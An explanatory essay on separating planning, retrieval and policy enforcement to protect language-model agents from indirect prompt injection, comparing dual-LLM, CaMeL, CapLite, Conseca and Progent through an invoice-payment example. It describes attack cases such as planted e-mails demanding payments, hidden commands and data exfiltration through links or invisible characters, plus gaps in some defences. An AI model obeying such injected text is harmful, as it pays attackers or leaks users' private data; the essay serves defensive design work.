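# Separating planning, retrieval and policy enforcement in language-model agents

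## How a language-model agent works, and which parts can be separated

A language-model agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as e-mail, search or payment. The model itself only produces text, so the developer adds ordinary software that recognises certain outputs as tool requests, runs the tool and returns the result to the model. In the usual design, one model does everything else, including interpreting the user's request, reading the tools' results, judging whether an action is acceptable and writing the reply.

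An agent's tools can return text that anyone could have written, such as an e-mail or a web page, and that text can change what the agent does next. Many security researchers therefore want to divide the agent's work among components with different powers, so that outside text cannot determine its actions. Others doubt that the benefits of this division outweigh its drawbacks.

### The agent loop

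The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Michael Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this loop in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The software first assembles a prompt, the text the model will continue, from general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a few facts about the machine and the user's message. The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. After a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer.

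Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so a web page that the agent fetched at the second step is still in the model's input at the twentieth, and remains there when the user asks a follow-up question. Once the record grows too long for the model, Codex replaces it with a condensed version. Each item in the initial prompt has a role, which indicates how much weight the model should give it. Bolin lists the roles in decreasing order of priority as system, developer, user and assistant. Roles do not isolate the items from one another, because the model receives everything in one sequence and computes its next output from all of it.

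### Paying the plumber

Suppose a user types "Pay the invoice the plumber e-mailed me," and the agent has tools to search the mailbox, open an attachment and make a payment. Normally, the model calls the search tool, and the software appends the plumber's e-mail to the prompt. The model then opens the attachment, finds the amount, 180 pounds, and an account number, and calls the payment tool with both. The software adds the bank's confirmation to the prompt, and the model writes "I have paid the plumber 180 pounds."

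Now an attacker sends the same user an e-mail with the subject "Plumber invoice". In it, the attacker writes that the plumber requires a deposit and that the assistant must transfer 900 pounds to a certain account before paying the bill. The search returns this message along with the real one, and the software appends both. If the model follows the attacker's instruction as it would the user's, it calls the payment tool twice. Both calls are well formed and come from the user's own agent, so the payment tool executes them.

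A different attacker has got into the plumber's mailbox and changes the account number on the invoice before it goes out, leaving the job, the date and the 180 pounds as they were. The agent searches, opens the attachment and pays, as on the ordinary day, but the money goes to the attacker. A human bookkeeper who trusted the invoice would make the same payment, because this fraud needs no trick aimed at language models.

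The altered account number succeeds whenever nobody compares it with an independent record, but the extra transfer succeeds only when the model obeys the planted sentence. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) measured how often attacks succeeded against one undefended agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, chat and travel tasks with planted attacks. The agent carried out the attacker's goal in 25.8% of attempts, averaged over three runs. It ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that they call weak, so the figure can't be used to predict how the best current models would behave. It does show that nothing in the loop itself stops the extra transfer, so any resistance has to come from the model.

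### Why the model has no parser to fall back on

The e-mail about the deposit is an indirect prompt injection, in which the agent follows instructions hidden in untrusted data as if the user had given them. Untrusted data here means any content an outsider may have written, including web pages, e-mails, documents and tool results. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instructions into the agent's message box. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) credits Greshake and colleagues with the first systematic account of the indirect form. It gives the example of a research agent that reads a web page containing a hidden command to append the user's e-mail address to the next search query. The command is in white type on a white background, so the user never sees it, but the model receives it like any other text.

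Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly thirty years old. A vulnerable website builds a database command by pasting a visitor's input into it, such as a surname between two quotation marks. If the visitor types a quotation mark followed by further commands, the database runs them, because its parser treats the mark as the end of the surname and the rest as code. Parameterised queries prevent this. The website first sends the command with a placeholder for the surname, and the database parses it and fixes its structure. The surname arrives only after parsing, so the database treats it as a string to look up, whatever characters it contains.

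Narisetty and colleagues note that engineers have used this kind of fix before. Buffer overflows (data that spills into memory holding a program's control information) and cross-site scripting (user input that a browser runs as code) also came from confusing data with commands. Engineers contained both problems by changing the structure of the system, after better recognition of malicious input had not been enough.

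Developers cannot directly separate commands from data in an agent as they can in a database, as David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A database handles commands and data by different processes, but a language model has only one process, which predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all the tokens so far. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, and a candidate who hides a line in the CV ordering the system to approve it. Developers can make the attack harder by putting markers around the CV or training the model to give it less authority, but both measures act on the same next-token prediction that the attacker is trying to steer.

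Natural language also lacks a grammar like SQL's, which lets a parser separate commands from data. The plumber's honest invoice probably says "please pay within 14 days to the account below", which is an instruction in untrusted data that the user wants the agent to follow. The attacker's demand for a deposit has the same grammatical form. Telling the two apart requires information that a parser doesn't have about who wrote each sentence and what the user meant.

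Researchers disagree about how much follows from this. Narisetty and colleagues conclude that developers must enforce the separation outside the model, citing measurements by Zverev and colleagues in which neither prompting nor fine-tuning reliably produced it. David C is more cautious and thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have a fix comparable to parameterised queries. The argument from grammar supports the claim that a model can't guarantee separation, but it doesn't establish that a well-trained model will fail often. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that some defences inside the model keep the success rates of ordinary attacks low.

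### Control flow and data flow

An agent's control flow is which tool calls run, in what order and under which conditions. Its data flow is the values that pass into those calls and conditions. Of the two attacks on the plumber's invoice, the demand for a deposit alters the control flow by adding a payment the user never asked for. The forged account number corrupts one value in the data flow without changing the control flow.

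| What reaches the mailbox | Tool calls | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| The genuine invoice | search, open, pay | 180 pounds to the plumber |
| The genuine invoice and the demand for a deposit | search, open, pay, pay | 900 pounds to the attacker, 180 to the plumber |
| The invoice with a new account number | search, open, pay | 180 pounds to the attacker |

A design can protect an agent's choice of actions and leave the content of those actions exposed. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that a user asks to send today's schedule to his boss, John Doe. The assistant commits in advance to two calls, one that reads the calendar and one that sends an e-mail to John Doe's address. An attacker who has planted text in a calendar entry cannot make the assistant send a second e-mail or choose another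 recipient, but he can still rewrite the body of the e-mail. Security researchers call this protection control-flow integrity, meaning that untrusted data cannot add or reorder the agent's actions. In the plumber example, it would prevent the loss of the 900 pounds, but the customer could still lose the 180.

Conditions make the separation between control flow and data slightly less strict. If the user says "pay it if it's under 200 pounds", a number in the invoice determines whether the agent makes the payment. Whoever writes that number therefore has some influence over the control flow, but only between branches the user specified.

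### The four jobs

An agent that pays an invoice does four kinds of work. First, a component called the planner interprets the user's intent and turns one English sentence into steps such as search, open and pay. Second, the agent retrieves outside material, which includes determining which mailboxes and files it may search for this user. Third, it enforces policy by deciding whether a payment of this size to this account may go ahead. Fourth, it generates text, both when it writes the final message to the user and when it reads an amount and an account number from a badly scanned attachment.

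An ordinary agent does all of this with one model and one context. But the model has no direct access to the bank. It produces a request, and software acts on it, so a designer can split the loop between the two. A designer can put a policy check there, which is code outside the model that allows or denies each tool call. A designer can also give the scanned attachment to a quarantined model, which reads untrusted data but cannot call tools. An orchestrator (ordinary software that runs the plan) can then pass the account number from the quarantined model to the payment tool without showing it to the planner.

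Existing agents separate some of these parts, but unevenly. Codex runs its own shell tool's commands in a sandbox, a restricted area of the machine. According to Bolin, the sandbox doesn't cover third-party tools that users add, and those tools have to enforce their own limits.

### What older computer security contributes

Proposals for separation borrow heavily from work that the United States military funded in the 1970s. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and had to assume that some of them were hostile. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson required the monitor to be tamper-proof, to run on every such attempt, and to be small enough to analyse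 and test completely.

Anderson's example of failure was the Honeywell 635, a commercial machine of the day. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but programs called the operating system for input and output, and the hardware suspended the check while most of the operating system ran. The operating system had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify it as the monitor. An agent has a similar gap in its checks if its sandbox covers one tool but not the others.

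A rule in the prompt, such as "never pay an account the user has not paid before", fails Anderson's test more thoroughly. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), a study of agents as operating systems, argues that the rule reaches the model in the same input as the data it is meant to control, so the data can override it, however well the rule is worded or the model is trained. On this argument, moving the rule outside the model is necessary but not enough. The check also has to cover every path to an action, and if the check is itself a model, it too receives text that the agent controls.

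A working monitor may also check the wrong thing. Anderson's list records who may do what. Both payments to the attacker come from the user's own agent, which is allowed to pay bills, so a check on identity alone would approve them. The security literature calls such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program manipulated into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. David C describes language models as inherently confusable deputies and advises designers to limit what the deputy can do.

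Saltzer and Schroeder gave similar advice in their 1975 survey, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They wrote that every program should run with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", a principle they called least privilege, and that access should be refused unless somebody has granted it. An agent that pays a plumber's bill doesn't need to delete mail or change passwords. It does need to make payments, so applying least privilege to the whole agent limits the loss but doesn't prevent either theft. Applying it to each component gives more protection, because the component that reads the attachment doesn't need the payment tool.

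The remaining idea concerns where information has been. Kenneth Biba, in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), gave every program and every piece of data an integrity level, a grade of how far one may trust it. Under his low-water-mark policy a program *s* that reads an object *o* drops to the lower of the two levels:

il′(*s*) = min(il(*s*), il(*o*))

and may afterwards modify an object only if that object's level is no higher than its own. Biba proved that under these rules information can never climb to a higher level than the one it started from, however many programs pass it along.

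In the plumber's case with two levels, the user's request and the bank account are high, and incoming mail is low. The agent starts high, drops to low when it reads an e-mail, and can then no longer pay anyone. Both attackers fail, but the plumber isn't paid either. Biba himself wrote that the policy has "rather disagreeable behavior", because a program can lose access to what it needs and have to start again to recover it. Narisetty and colleagues, who apply the rule to agents, let the agent return to high only by endorsement through a trusted channel, as when the user confirms the account number. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that such confirmations slow the work down, and that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions.

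### Four positions

Advocates of planning first want the planner to decide on the tool calls from the user's request alone, before any component that can act reads untrusted data. Advocates of an external policy check leave the agent's planning unrestricted and rely on code outside the model to block any call that exceeds the user's authority. A group more concerned with company documents and databases wants the system to enforce permissions at retrieval, so that the model never receives material the user is not allowed to see. Defenders of the single agent would keep one model and one context, train the model to resist injected instructions, and limit the damage when it fails to resist them. They expect the loss of useful work from separation to outweigh the harm from the attacks it would prevent.

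## The case for planning before the agent reads untrusted data

Advocates of planning first assume that an attacker will sometimes fool the model, and try to build the agent so that a fooled model can do little harm. Willison (2023) proposed an early design of this kind in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. Two years later, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues stated the principle behind it: once a model has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action that damages the system or its environment.

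The principle covers what the model writes as well as the tools it calls. If the model puts private data in a link's address and the user clicks the link, the data goes to the website's owner. Putting the data in an image's address is worse, because displaying the image sends the data without a click. Willison would therefore bar a model that handles both untrusted text and private data from producing outbound links or images.

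In a commentary on Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' paper, Willison recommends assuming that an attacker who gets any text into a model's input controls everything the model then produces, including its tool calls. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic, since most attacks failed even against the weak model that Narisetty and colleagues tested. But an attacker can keep trying, and a designer who assumes the worst doesn't have to estimate how often attacks will fail. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that anyone can make a general-purpose agent reliably safe with current models, so they accept less capable agents and propose six patterns for building them.

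*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a software-checked proof of a version of the principle. It compares a real agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same restrictions, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent counts as secure if injections reveal nothing about the user's data beyond what an attacker could learn from the reference agent. An agent meets this standard if the software running it permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call, no later than the first untrusted read. The result holds however often the model obeys injections, provided that each injection triggers a single call, the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, and the attacker sees the agent's messages but not their timing.

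In one of Dongol's examples, an agent reads an e-mail, then a secret, and then gives up its sending tool. A call injected through the e-mail can send the secret before the agent gives up the tool. If the agent gives up the tool after reading the e-mail but before reading the secret, an injection can still send whatever the agent remembers from earlier sessions. Giving up the tool before reading the e-mail is the only order that prevents both leaks.

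Dongol's theorem covers data leaks but not actions such as the transfer of 900 pounds to the attacker. An agent that gives up its payment tool before opening the mail also can't do the user's own task of paying the plumber. Designs that plan first are meant to allow only the planned payment, so they need a way to distinguish it from any other.

### Restricting what the model sees

The strictest of the six patterns, the action-selector, never shows the model the results of its actions, so text planted in a database or on a web page can't influence it. The model translates the user's request into one of several predefined actions, and the software carries it out. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a customer-service chatbot that can retrieve a link to the customer's last order, or direct the customer to the page for changing a password or payment details. However, the developer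 has to foresee every request. For an assistant that finds and sorts files, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues conclude that this pattern shifts most of the work to writing the commands and loses most of the benefit of a model that can search by meaning.

The action-selector still reads the user's message, which may contain an attack. The context-minimisation pattern limits this risk by deleting the message once the model no longer needs it. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and tells it to give a large discount. The model first turns the message into a database query. The software then removes the message from the context, so the model writes its answer from the query and the results without seeing the instruction about the discount.

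It can be hard to delete enough untrusted text to block an injection while keeping the agent useful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a medical chatbot that summarises a patient's symptoms, obtains a diagnosis from a doctor or a database and explains it to the patient. If the software deletes only the patient's message, the summary may still carry an injection that the patient planted. But if it also deletes the summary, the explanation can't respond to anything the patient said. The researchers suggest making the model enter the symptoms in a form with no free-text fields, which should keep the chatbot mostly useful if symptoms fit such a form.

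In the plan-then-execute pattern, the agent can read the results of its tool calls but must commit to the calls beforehand. This guarantees control-flow integrity, but the strength of the guarantee depends on how much the plan specifies. If a file assistant commits only to using the commands that find and move files, an injection could make it find sensitive files and copy them to a public network drive with those commands alone.

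Limiting the number of calls doesn't solve this either. In another of Dongol's examples, an agent may send one message per run, and the user has authorised it to share her calendar with anyone who requests a meeting. The attacker's meeting request also asks for a private reset code. The model sends the code before the planned reply, which uses up the one message, so the software blocks the reply. Similarly, a limit of one payment would let the attacker collect 900 pounds and leave the plumber unpaid. The plan therefore has to specify the calls themselves, and ordinary software has to execute them.

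Some tasks need a plan that leaves room for unknowns. Given the request "Notify my regular collaborators that I will be on vacation next week", the assistant must search the mailbox to find out who the collaborators are and how many e-mails to send. A plan can handle this with a loop, but the contents of the mailbox then determine who receives the message. For reasons like this, Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, recommend adding other protections around the plan, including least privilege, tools limited to the task at hand and a sandbox for any code the agent runs.

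The map-reduce pattern prevents one document from influencing how the agent treats another. Suppose a user wants the agent to find this month's invoices among many files and e-mail them to the accounting department. A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A second step sends the files that received a yes. This step can be ordinary code, or a model that receives only answers whose format the software has checked.

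An attacker can get a malicious file counted as an invoice, but could achieve the same result by sending an actual invoice. With the same design, a shopping assistant can read product reviews without a review of one toaster discrediting another toaster. Each document can still influence how it is treated, so a job applicant can inflate the score that a model gives his CV.

### The dual-LLM pattern

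Map-reduce is a special case of the design Willison published in April 2023, which divides the agent into a planner (Willison's "privileged LLM"), a quarantined model and an orchestrator (his "controller"). The planner can request tool calls but never receives untrusted data. The designer should expect the quarantined model to "go rogue at any moment".

Willison gives the example of a request to summarise the latest e-mail. The planner instructs the orchestrator to fetch the message and store it as `$VAR1`, which the orchestrator does without showing the planner the text. The planner then instructs it to call the quarantined model with the prompt "Summarize this: $VAR1". The orchestrator replaces `$VAR1` with the e-mail, sends the prompt to the quarantined model, stores the summary as `$VAR2` and notifies the planner only that the summary is ready. Finally, the planner instructs the orchestrator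 to display a short introduction followed by `$VAR2`, and the orchestrator inserts the summary on the user's screen.

The planner refers to the e-mail by variable name and never reads its contents. If the e-mail contains an instruction to delete the mailbox, the only model that reads the instruction can't delete anything. The variable names work much like placeholders in a parameterised database query. The comparison doesn't hold for the quarantined model, which has to interpret the e-mail to summarise it, so the e-mail can still determine what the summary says.

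*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) criticises the pattern for returning no context from the quarantined model to the planner. Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model sorts text into a fixed set of categories, the orchestrator can check that its answer exactly matches one of them and pass it on. An attacker may still cause a wrong classification, but can't send the planner any other text.

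Willison called the solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that exposes the planner to untrusted text undoes the protection. The pattern also treats everything the user enters as trusted, so it fails if someone tricks the user into pasting an attacker's text into the request. The summary shown on the screen can also contain an attacker's instructions to the user. Willison imagines an e-mail that makes the quarantined model output private text encoded as an unreadable string, with instructions to paste it into a certain website in return for a funny picture of a monkey.

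Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that the quarantined model can leak any private material it receives. If it drafts a reply to the attacker from the user's recent e-mails, it can hide their contents in the draft as invisible characters, and the planner then sends the draft without reading it. Dongol describes a related leak in a plan that reads a secret and an e-mail, then sends the e-mail back to its author. The injection replaces the e-mail with the secret in the variable that held it, so the plan sends the secret without the injection making a tool call. An agent can avoid this leak by discarding any changes that injected instructions make to the plan's variables.

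Willison's planner can request one step at a time, so it doesn't have to finish planning before the agent starts reading untrusted data. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) compares two later systems. In Fides, the planner writes one step per turn, and the software hides the results of earlier steps behind variable names. In CaMeL, the planner writes the whole plan at the start. Both systems keep untrusted data from the planner, as the guarantee requires, and planning everything in advance is one way to ensure this. However, a plan made in advance can't directly use what the agent discovers while carrying it out, unless the system permits replanning or some limited feedback (*Twin Agent*, 2026).

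### CaMeL

In the remaining pattern from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, code-then-execute, the planner writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models. The best-known example is CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025 in work from Google DeepMind. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works and extends it.

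The planner receives the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python that excludes, among other things, loops that can repeat indefinitely. An interpreter, which serves as the orchestrator, runs the program line by line and makes the tool calls. When the program needs information from a piece of text, it calls the quarantined model like any other function and specifies the type of answer required.

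In a three-line example from Nikolaou and colleagues, the program reads the messages in a chat channel, asks the quarantined model to extract Bob's e-mail address from them, and sends "Meeting at 3pm" to that address. The planner writes all three lines before anything reads the channel. An attacker who posts an injection there can't add a line to the program, but can try to make the quarantined model return a different address, which the program would then use.

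Willison's pattern has no defence against this, because the tool call is what the user wanted and only its argument is wrong. CaMeL therefore attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value. One tag lists the value's sources, and another lists its permitted readers. A value computed from other values inherits their tags under information-flow control rules.

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function written for that tool. The function receives the tool's name, the arguments and their tags, and returns a decision to allow or deny the call, with a reason. A policy for sending e-mail might block any recipient whose address came from a channel that outsiders can write to. Foerster and colleagues mention a policy that uses the other tag, which records who may read the data. It blocks a confidential document from being sent to anyone who isn't a permitted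 reader, even when the quarantined model has taken that person's address from injected text.

In CaMeL, the program fixes the control flow for any task and any tool, whatever the quarantined model does, but the policies protect the data flow only where somebody has written a suitable one. The tags can also miss some of the untrusted data's influence. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that CaMeL doesn't tag a variable when the program skips an assignment to it, even though the variable's unchanged value can reveal which branch the untrusted data selected.

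Like Willison's design, CaMeL also treats the user's message as trusted. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, note that CaMeL doesn't inspect the agent's final answer, so a summary of a document can repeat a planted instruction to forward the file to an outside address. A person reading the summary might follow that instruction, even though the agent won't.

### The plumber's invoice as a program

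In response to "Pay the invoice the plumber e-mailed me," a planner in the style of CaMeL could write the following program before anything opens the mailbox:

```
messages = search_mailbox("plumber invoice")
chosen   = ask_quarantined("Which message has the plumber's invoice?", messages, MessageID)
invoice  = open_attachment(chosen)
account  = ask_quarantined("Which account should be paid?", invoice, AccountNumber)
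amount   = ask_quarantined("How many pounds are due?", invoice, Amount)
make_payment(account, amount)
```

In the first attack, someone e-mails a demand for a 900-pound deposit. The search returns this message and the plumber's real one, and the second line shows both to the quarantined model. The demand may lead the model to attempt the transfer, but the model has no payment tool, and the interpreter accepts only a message identifier from it. If the model chooses the plumber's message, the program pays the plumber 180 pounds. If it chooses the attacker's, the third line finds no attachment and the program stops, so the user may have to deal with the plumber's bill by hand. The 900-pound transfer fails in either case.

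An attacker who can guess what the program looks like would do better to attach a false invoice for 900 pounds to his message and try to get the quarantined model to select it. If he succeeds, the program's only payment goes to him. The plan stops him from adding a payment, so he has to redirect the one the user asked for, which requires a plausible invoice as well as an instruction. The planner could make this harder by searching only for mail from the plumber's known address.

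That precaution doesn't stop an attacker who controls the plumber's mailbox and has changed the account number on the genuine invoice. The first three lines run normally. In the fourth, the quarantined model correctly returns the account number on the invoice, which is the attacker's. The interpreter stores the number, tags it as coming from an e-mail attachment and passes it to the payment call. Unless a policy blocks the payment, the attacker receives 180 pounds. Separating the models doesn't help here, because the attacker hasn't tricked either of them into disobeying the user.

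Nikolaou and colleagues give an example of a policy that would intervene. It applies to every path through a program and permits a payment only if neither the recipient nor the amount is tainted, meaning derived from an untrusted source:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

The letters AG mean "always, on every path". Ordinary CaMeL applies its policies at each tool call, so it would search the mailbox and query the quarantined model before refusing the payment. CaMeLoT translates the program into a model of all its possible runs and checks them against the rule before the program runs. It would reject the invoice program before the search, because both of the payment's arguments come from an e-mail. It would then give the planner an example of a forbidden run and prompt it for a better program.

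If the account number appears only in the e-mail, no better program exists for this request. The rule stops both the forged invoice and the genuine one, much as Biba's low-water-mark policy did. To pay the plumber and refuse the attacker, the policy has to compare the number with something the attacker can't change, such as a list of accounts the user has approved. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) shows that with such a list alone, an injection can still pay an approved biller a second time. In the invoice program, the plan prevents this because it contains only one payment, and the list prevents that payment from going to an unapproved account. The list helps only if someone has already entered the plumber's real account number.

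### CapLite

CaMeL depends on a model to write a correct program. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested how well this works with 15 openly available models, 13 of them small (1.7 to 12 billion parameters). On AgentDojo, CaMeL allowed only 20 successful attacks in 13,935 attempts, but with the worst model it had no runnable program in 68% of runs. Three other defences ask the agent's model to write down which actions are allowed, as a policy, a graph of tool calls or a list of constraints. Each of these let attacks through on at least 11 of the 15 models. Errors in these permissions let attacks through, whereas an error in a CaMeL program mostly just makes the task fail.

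CapLite is designed to protect a call's arguments without relying on a program or policy written by a model. It uses fixed rules to derive its policy from the descriptions that come with the tools. A tool whose name and description begin with verbs such as "get" or "search" counts as read-only, and one with a verb such as "send" or "pay" counts as a write. CapLite blocks any tool it can't classify. Within each write, it treats recipients, accounts, amounts, web addresses and similar arguments as authority fields, because they determine whom or what the action affects.

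In CapLite, a planner that sees only the user's request and the tool descriptions first commits to a list of writes, with placeholders for values it doesn't know. Another component then makes up to ten read-only calls and can change its searches in response to what it finds. The agent fills the placeholders with the collected values. Finally, ordinary code compares each authority field with the user's request and allows the write only if the request states exactly that value. If a needed value appears only in a tool result, CapLite asks the user to confirm it.

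This design plans less in advance than CaMeL. The agent can investigate in any order, and only the writes must be fixed before it reads anything. But CapLite checks the destination of each read, because fetching a page from an attacker's website can leak private data in the address.

The user who wants to pay the plumber hasn't given an account number or an amount. CapLite would commit to one payment with both left blank, so the demand for a deposit couldn't add a second payment. It would then find the account number and amount in the invoice and ask the user to confirm them. With the forged invoice, the user would see the attacker's account number, and the money would be safe only if the user compared that number with the one on an earlier bill. If the user had typed the plumber's account number into the request, the code would have refused the attacker's number without asking.

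None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded against CapLite, while 2,322 succeeded against the undefended agent. This is less surprising than it looks, because each attack required a tool call that served the attacker, and CapLite's code refuses any write the planner hasn't committed to and any authority value the user hasn't stated or confirmed. Xu and colleagues learned more by removing parts of the design and repeating 7,432 of the attacks on eight of the models. When they let the planner add writes after reading, 53 attacks succeeded even though the code still checked every argument, because some of the attacker's goals needed only values that the user had mentioned. When they kept the committed writes but removed the argument check, 106 succeeded. Both rates are low, at 0.7% and 1.4%, but they show that planning first and checking arguments each stop some attacks that the other misses.

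CapLite doesn't restrict the text of a message, the date of an appointment or the agent's final answer. For each model, Xu and colleagues excluded 20 of AgentDojo's 949 test cases from the attack count because the attacker in those cases only wants a particular sentence to appear in the answer, which CapLite can't prevent. Under attack, CapLite completed 29.0% of tasks, while the undefended agent completed 50.2%. Nobody answered CapLite's requests for confirmation during the tests, so a task like the plumber's invoice would have counted as a failure.

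## The case for a policy check outside the model

At the end of a CapLite run, ordinary code compares each proposed write with what the user has authorised. Advocates of an external policy check would keep this step and drop the restrictions on planning. The agent could then read the whole mailbox and revise its next step after every message, as long as code outside the model decides whether each tool call runs.

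Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, argue for a policy check outside the model in guidance for companies building or running agents. "The model is never the control," they write, as quoted in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*. They consider refusing tool calls by default the most critical design pattern for securing agents. They also warn against giving one component access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside together.

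*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) argues for checking an agent's tool calls against a policy. An agent affects the outside world only through these calls, and each has a name and typed arguments that code can compare with a rule. The text the model reasons over has no such structure. A check on calls can therefore give the same result for the same call every time, even though the model's output varies.

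### A rule set for the plumber's invoice

When the model requests a tool call, the software intercepts the request before the tool runs. It then compares the user, the task, the tool's name and the arguments with a list of rules, and runs the call, refuses it or asks a person. For the request "Pay the invoice the plumber e-mailed me," the list could look like this:

```
user: the customer     task: pay one invoice

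1  deny   make_payment                     if this task has already made a payment
2  allow  search_mailbox, open_attachment
3  allow  make_payment(account, amount)    if account is approved and amount <= 200
4  ask    make_payment(account, amount)    if amount <= 200
5  deny   every other call
```

The software applies the first rule that matches. The user chose the approved accounts and the 200-pound limit earlier, and none of the agent's tools can change them. Suppose the plumber's real account is one of the approved accounts.

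In the first attack, the model reads the demand for a deposit and tries to pay 900 pounds to the attacker. The account isn't approved and the amount is over the limit, so the call matches only rule 5 and the software refuses it. The model receives an error message and can still pay the plumber 180 pounds under rule 3. The user loses nothing, even though the model obeyed the attacker.

A more careful attacker would demand 150 pounds. Rule 4 then requires the user to confirm the payment. If the user agrees, the attacker gets the money and rule 1 blocks the plumber's payment.

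In the second attack, the invoice carries the attacker's account number. The amount is still 180 pounds, so the call matches rule 4 and the software asks the user. A payment to the plumber's usual account would have gone through without a question, so an attentive user can take the question as a warning. But if the user has never paid this plumber before, a genuine invoice would lead to the same question, and the user has to verify the account number some other way.

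The rules limit which calls can run, but the model still chooses among the permitted calls after reading the attacker's text. If the electricity company is also on the approved list, an injection could make the agent pay it 150 pounds instead of paying the plumber.

### Rules for each task

These five rules suit a single request. A fixed list for every request would either block legitimate work or permit too much, because sending an e-mail can be necessary in one task and a leak in another. In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) propose a system called Conseca, in which a language model writes a new policy for each task and ordinary code enforces it.

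The model that writes the policy receives the user's request, the tools' documentation and any context the developer trusts. In the prototype, this context includes the user's name, the e-mail addresses in the mailbox and the names of files, but not the text of any message. Conseca isolates the policy writer from untrusted data, whereas the dual-LLM pattern isolates the planner. The agent itself reads everything, and Conseca doesn't restrict how it plans.

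For each tool, the policy states whether the agent may use it, what conditions its arguments must meet, and why. In one example, Alice asks the agent to answer her urgent work e-mails. The policy forbids deleting mail, and permits sending it only from Alice's account, to an address containing "@work.com", with "urgent" in the subject line. The reasons are in plain English so that a person can check them against the conditions. That would be useful here, because the stated reason limits recipients to a list of colleagues, but the condition accepts any address containing "@work.com".

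Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 file and e-mail tasks that they wrote themselves, using Gemini 1.5 Pro. Over five trials, the agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.0 with Conseca, 12.2 with a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, and none with a fixed policy that forbade all changes. They also planted an e-mail asking the agent to forward every message about urgent security vulnerabilities to an employee. The unrestricted agent forwarded the messages even when the user had only asked it to sort mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except when the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent e-mails. This was a single attack on a prototype, so it illustrates the mechanism but is little evidence of how often Conseca would fail.

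The policy writer's isolation also limits the tasks Conseca can handle. If the user says "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email", the policy writer can't see the email and so can't predict which tools the agent will need. Progent lets the policy change as the agent reads, and is designed to stop attackers from exploiting the changes.

A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments, such as a maximum amount, a set of recipients or a text pattern. The software applies the forbidding rules first, then the allowing rules, and blocks any call that matches neither. A rule can also specify whether, after a refusal, the software stops the agent, asks the user, or returns an error message so that the agent can try something else.

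Progent's conditions refer only to the call's own arguments, so they can't express rule 1 of the invoice list, which depends on an earlier payment. Progent could get the same effect by withdrawing permission to pay once the first payment goes through. Conseca also checks each call without regard to previous ones.

Shi and colleagues illustrate Progent's policy updates with an example in which a user asks the agent to do whatever Alice lists in an e-mail called "TODOs for the week". From this request alone, a language model writes a policy that permits only a search for that e-mail. In the e-mail, Alice asks for a summary of recent mail to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the policy model proposes to permit three more tools, which read mail, look up the user's Slack name and post a message. Once the agent finds the Slack name, the policy model proposes to permit messages to that name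 only. The agent then reads the recent mail, in which an attacker has planted an instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. If the injected instruction also misleads the policy model, that model proposes to permit sending e-mail.

Progent sorts these proposals with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can hold together. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all tool calls that policy *P* permits. A new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

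*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

which means that it permits nothing the old policy would have blocked. Restricting Slack messages to one name passes this test. Adding the three tools fails it, as does adding the e-mail tool, so both changes need approval. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can only shrink, whatever the policy model reads. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement.

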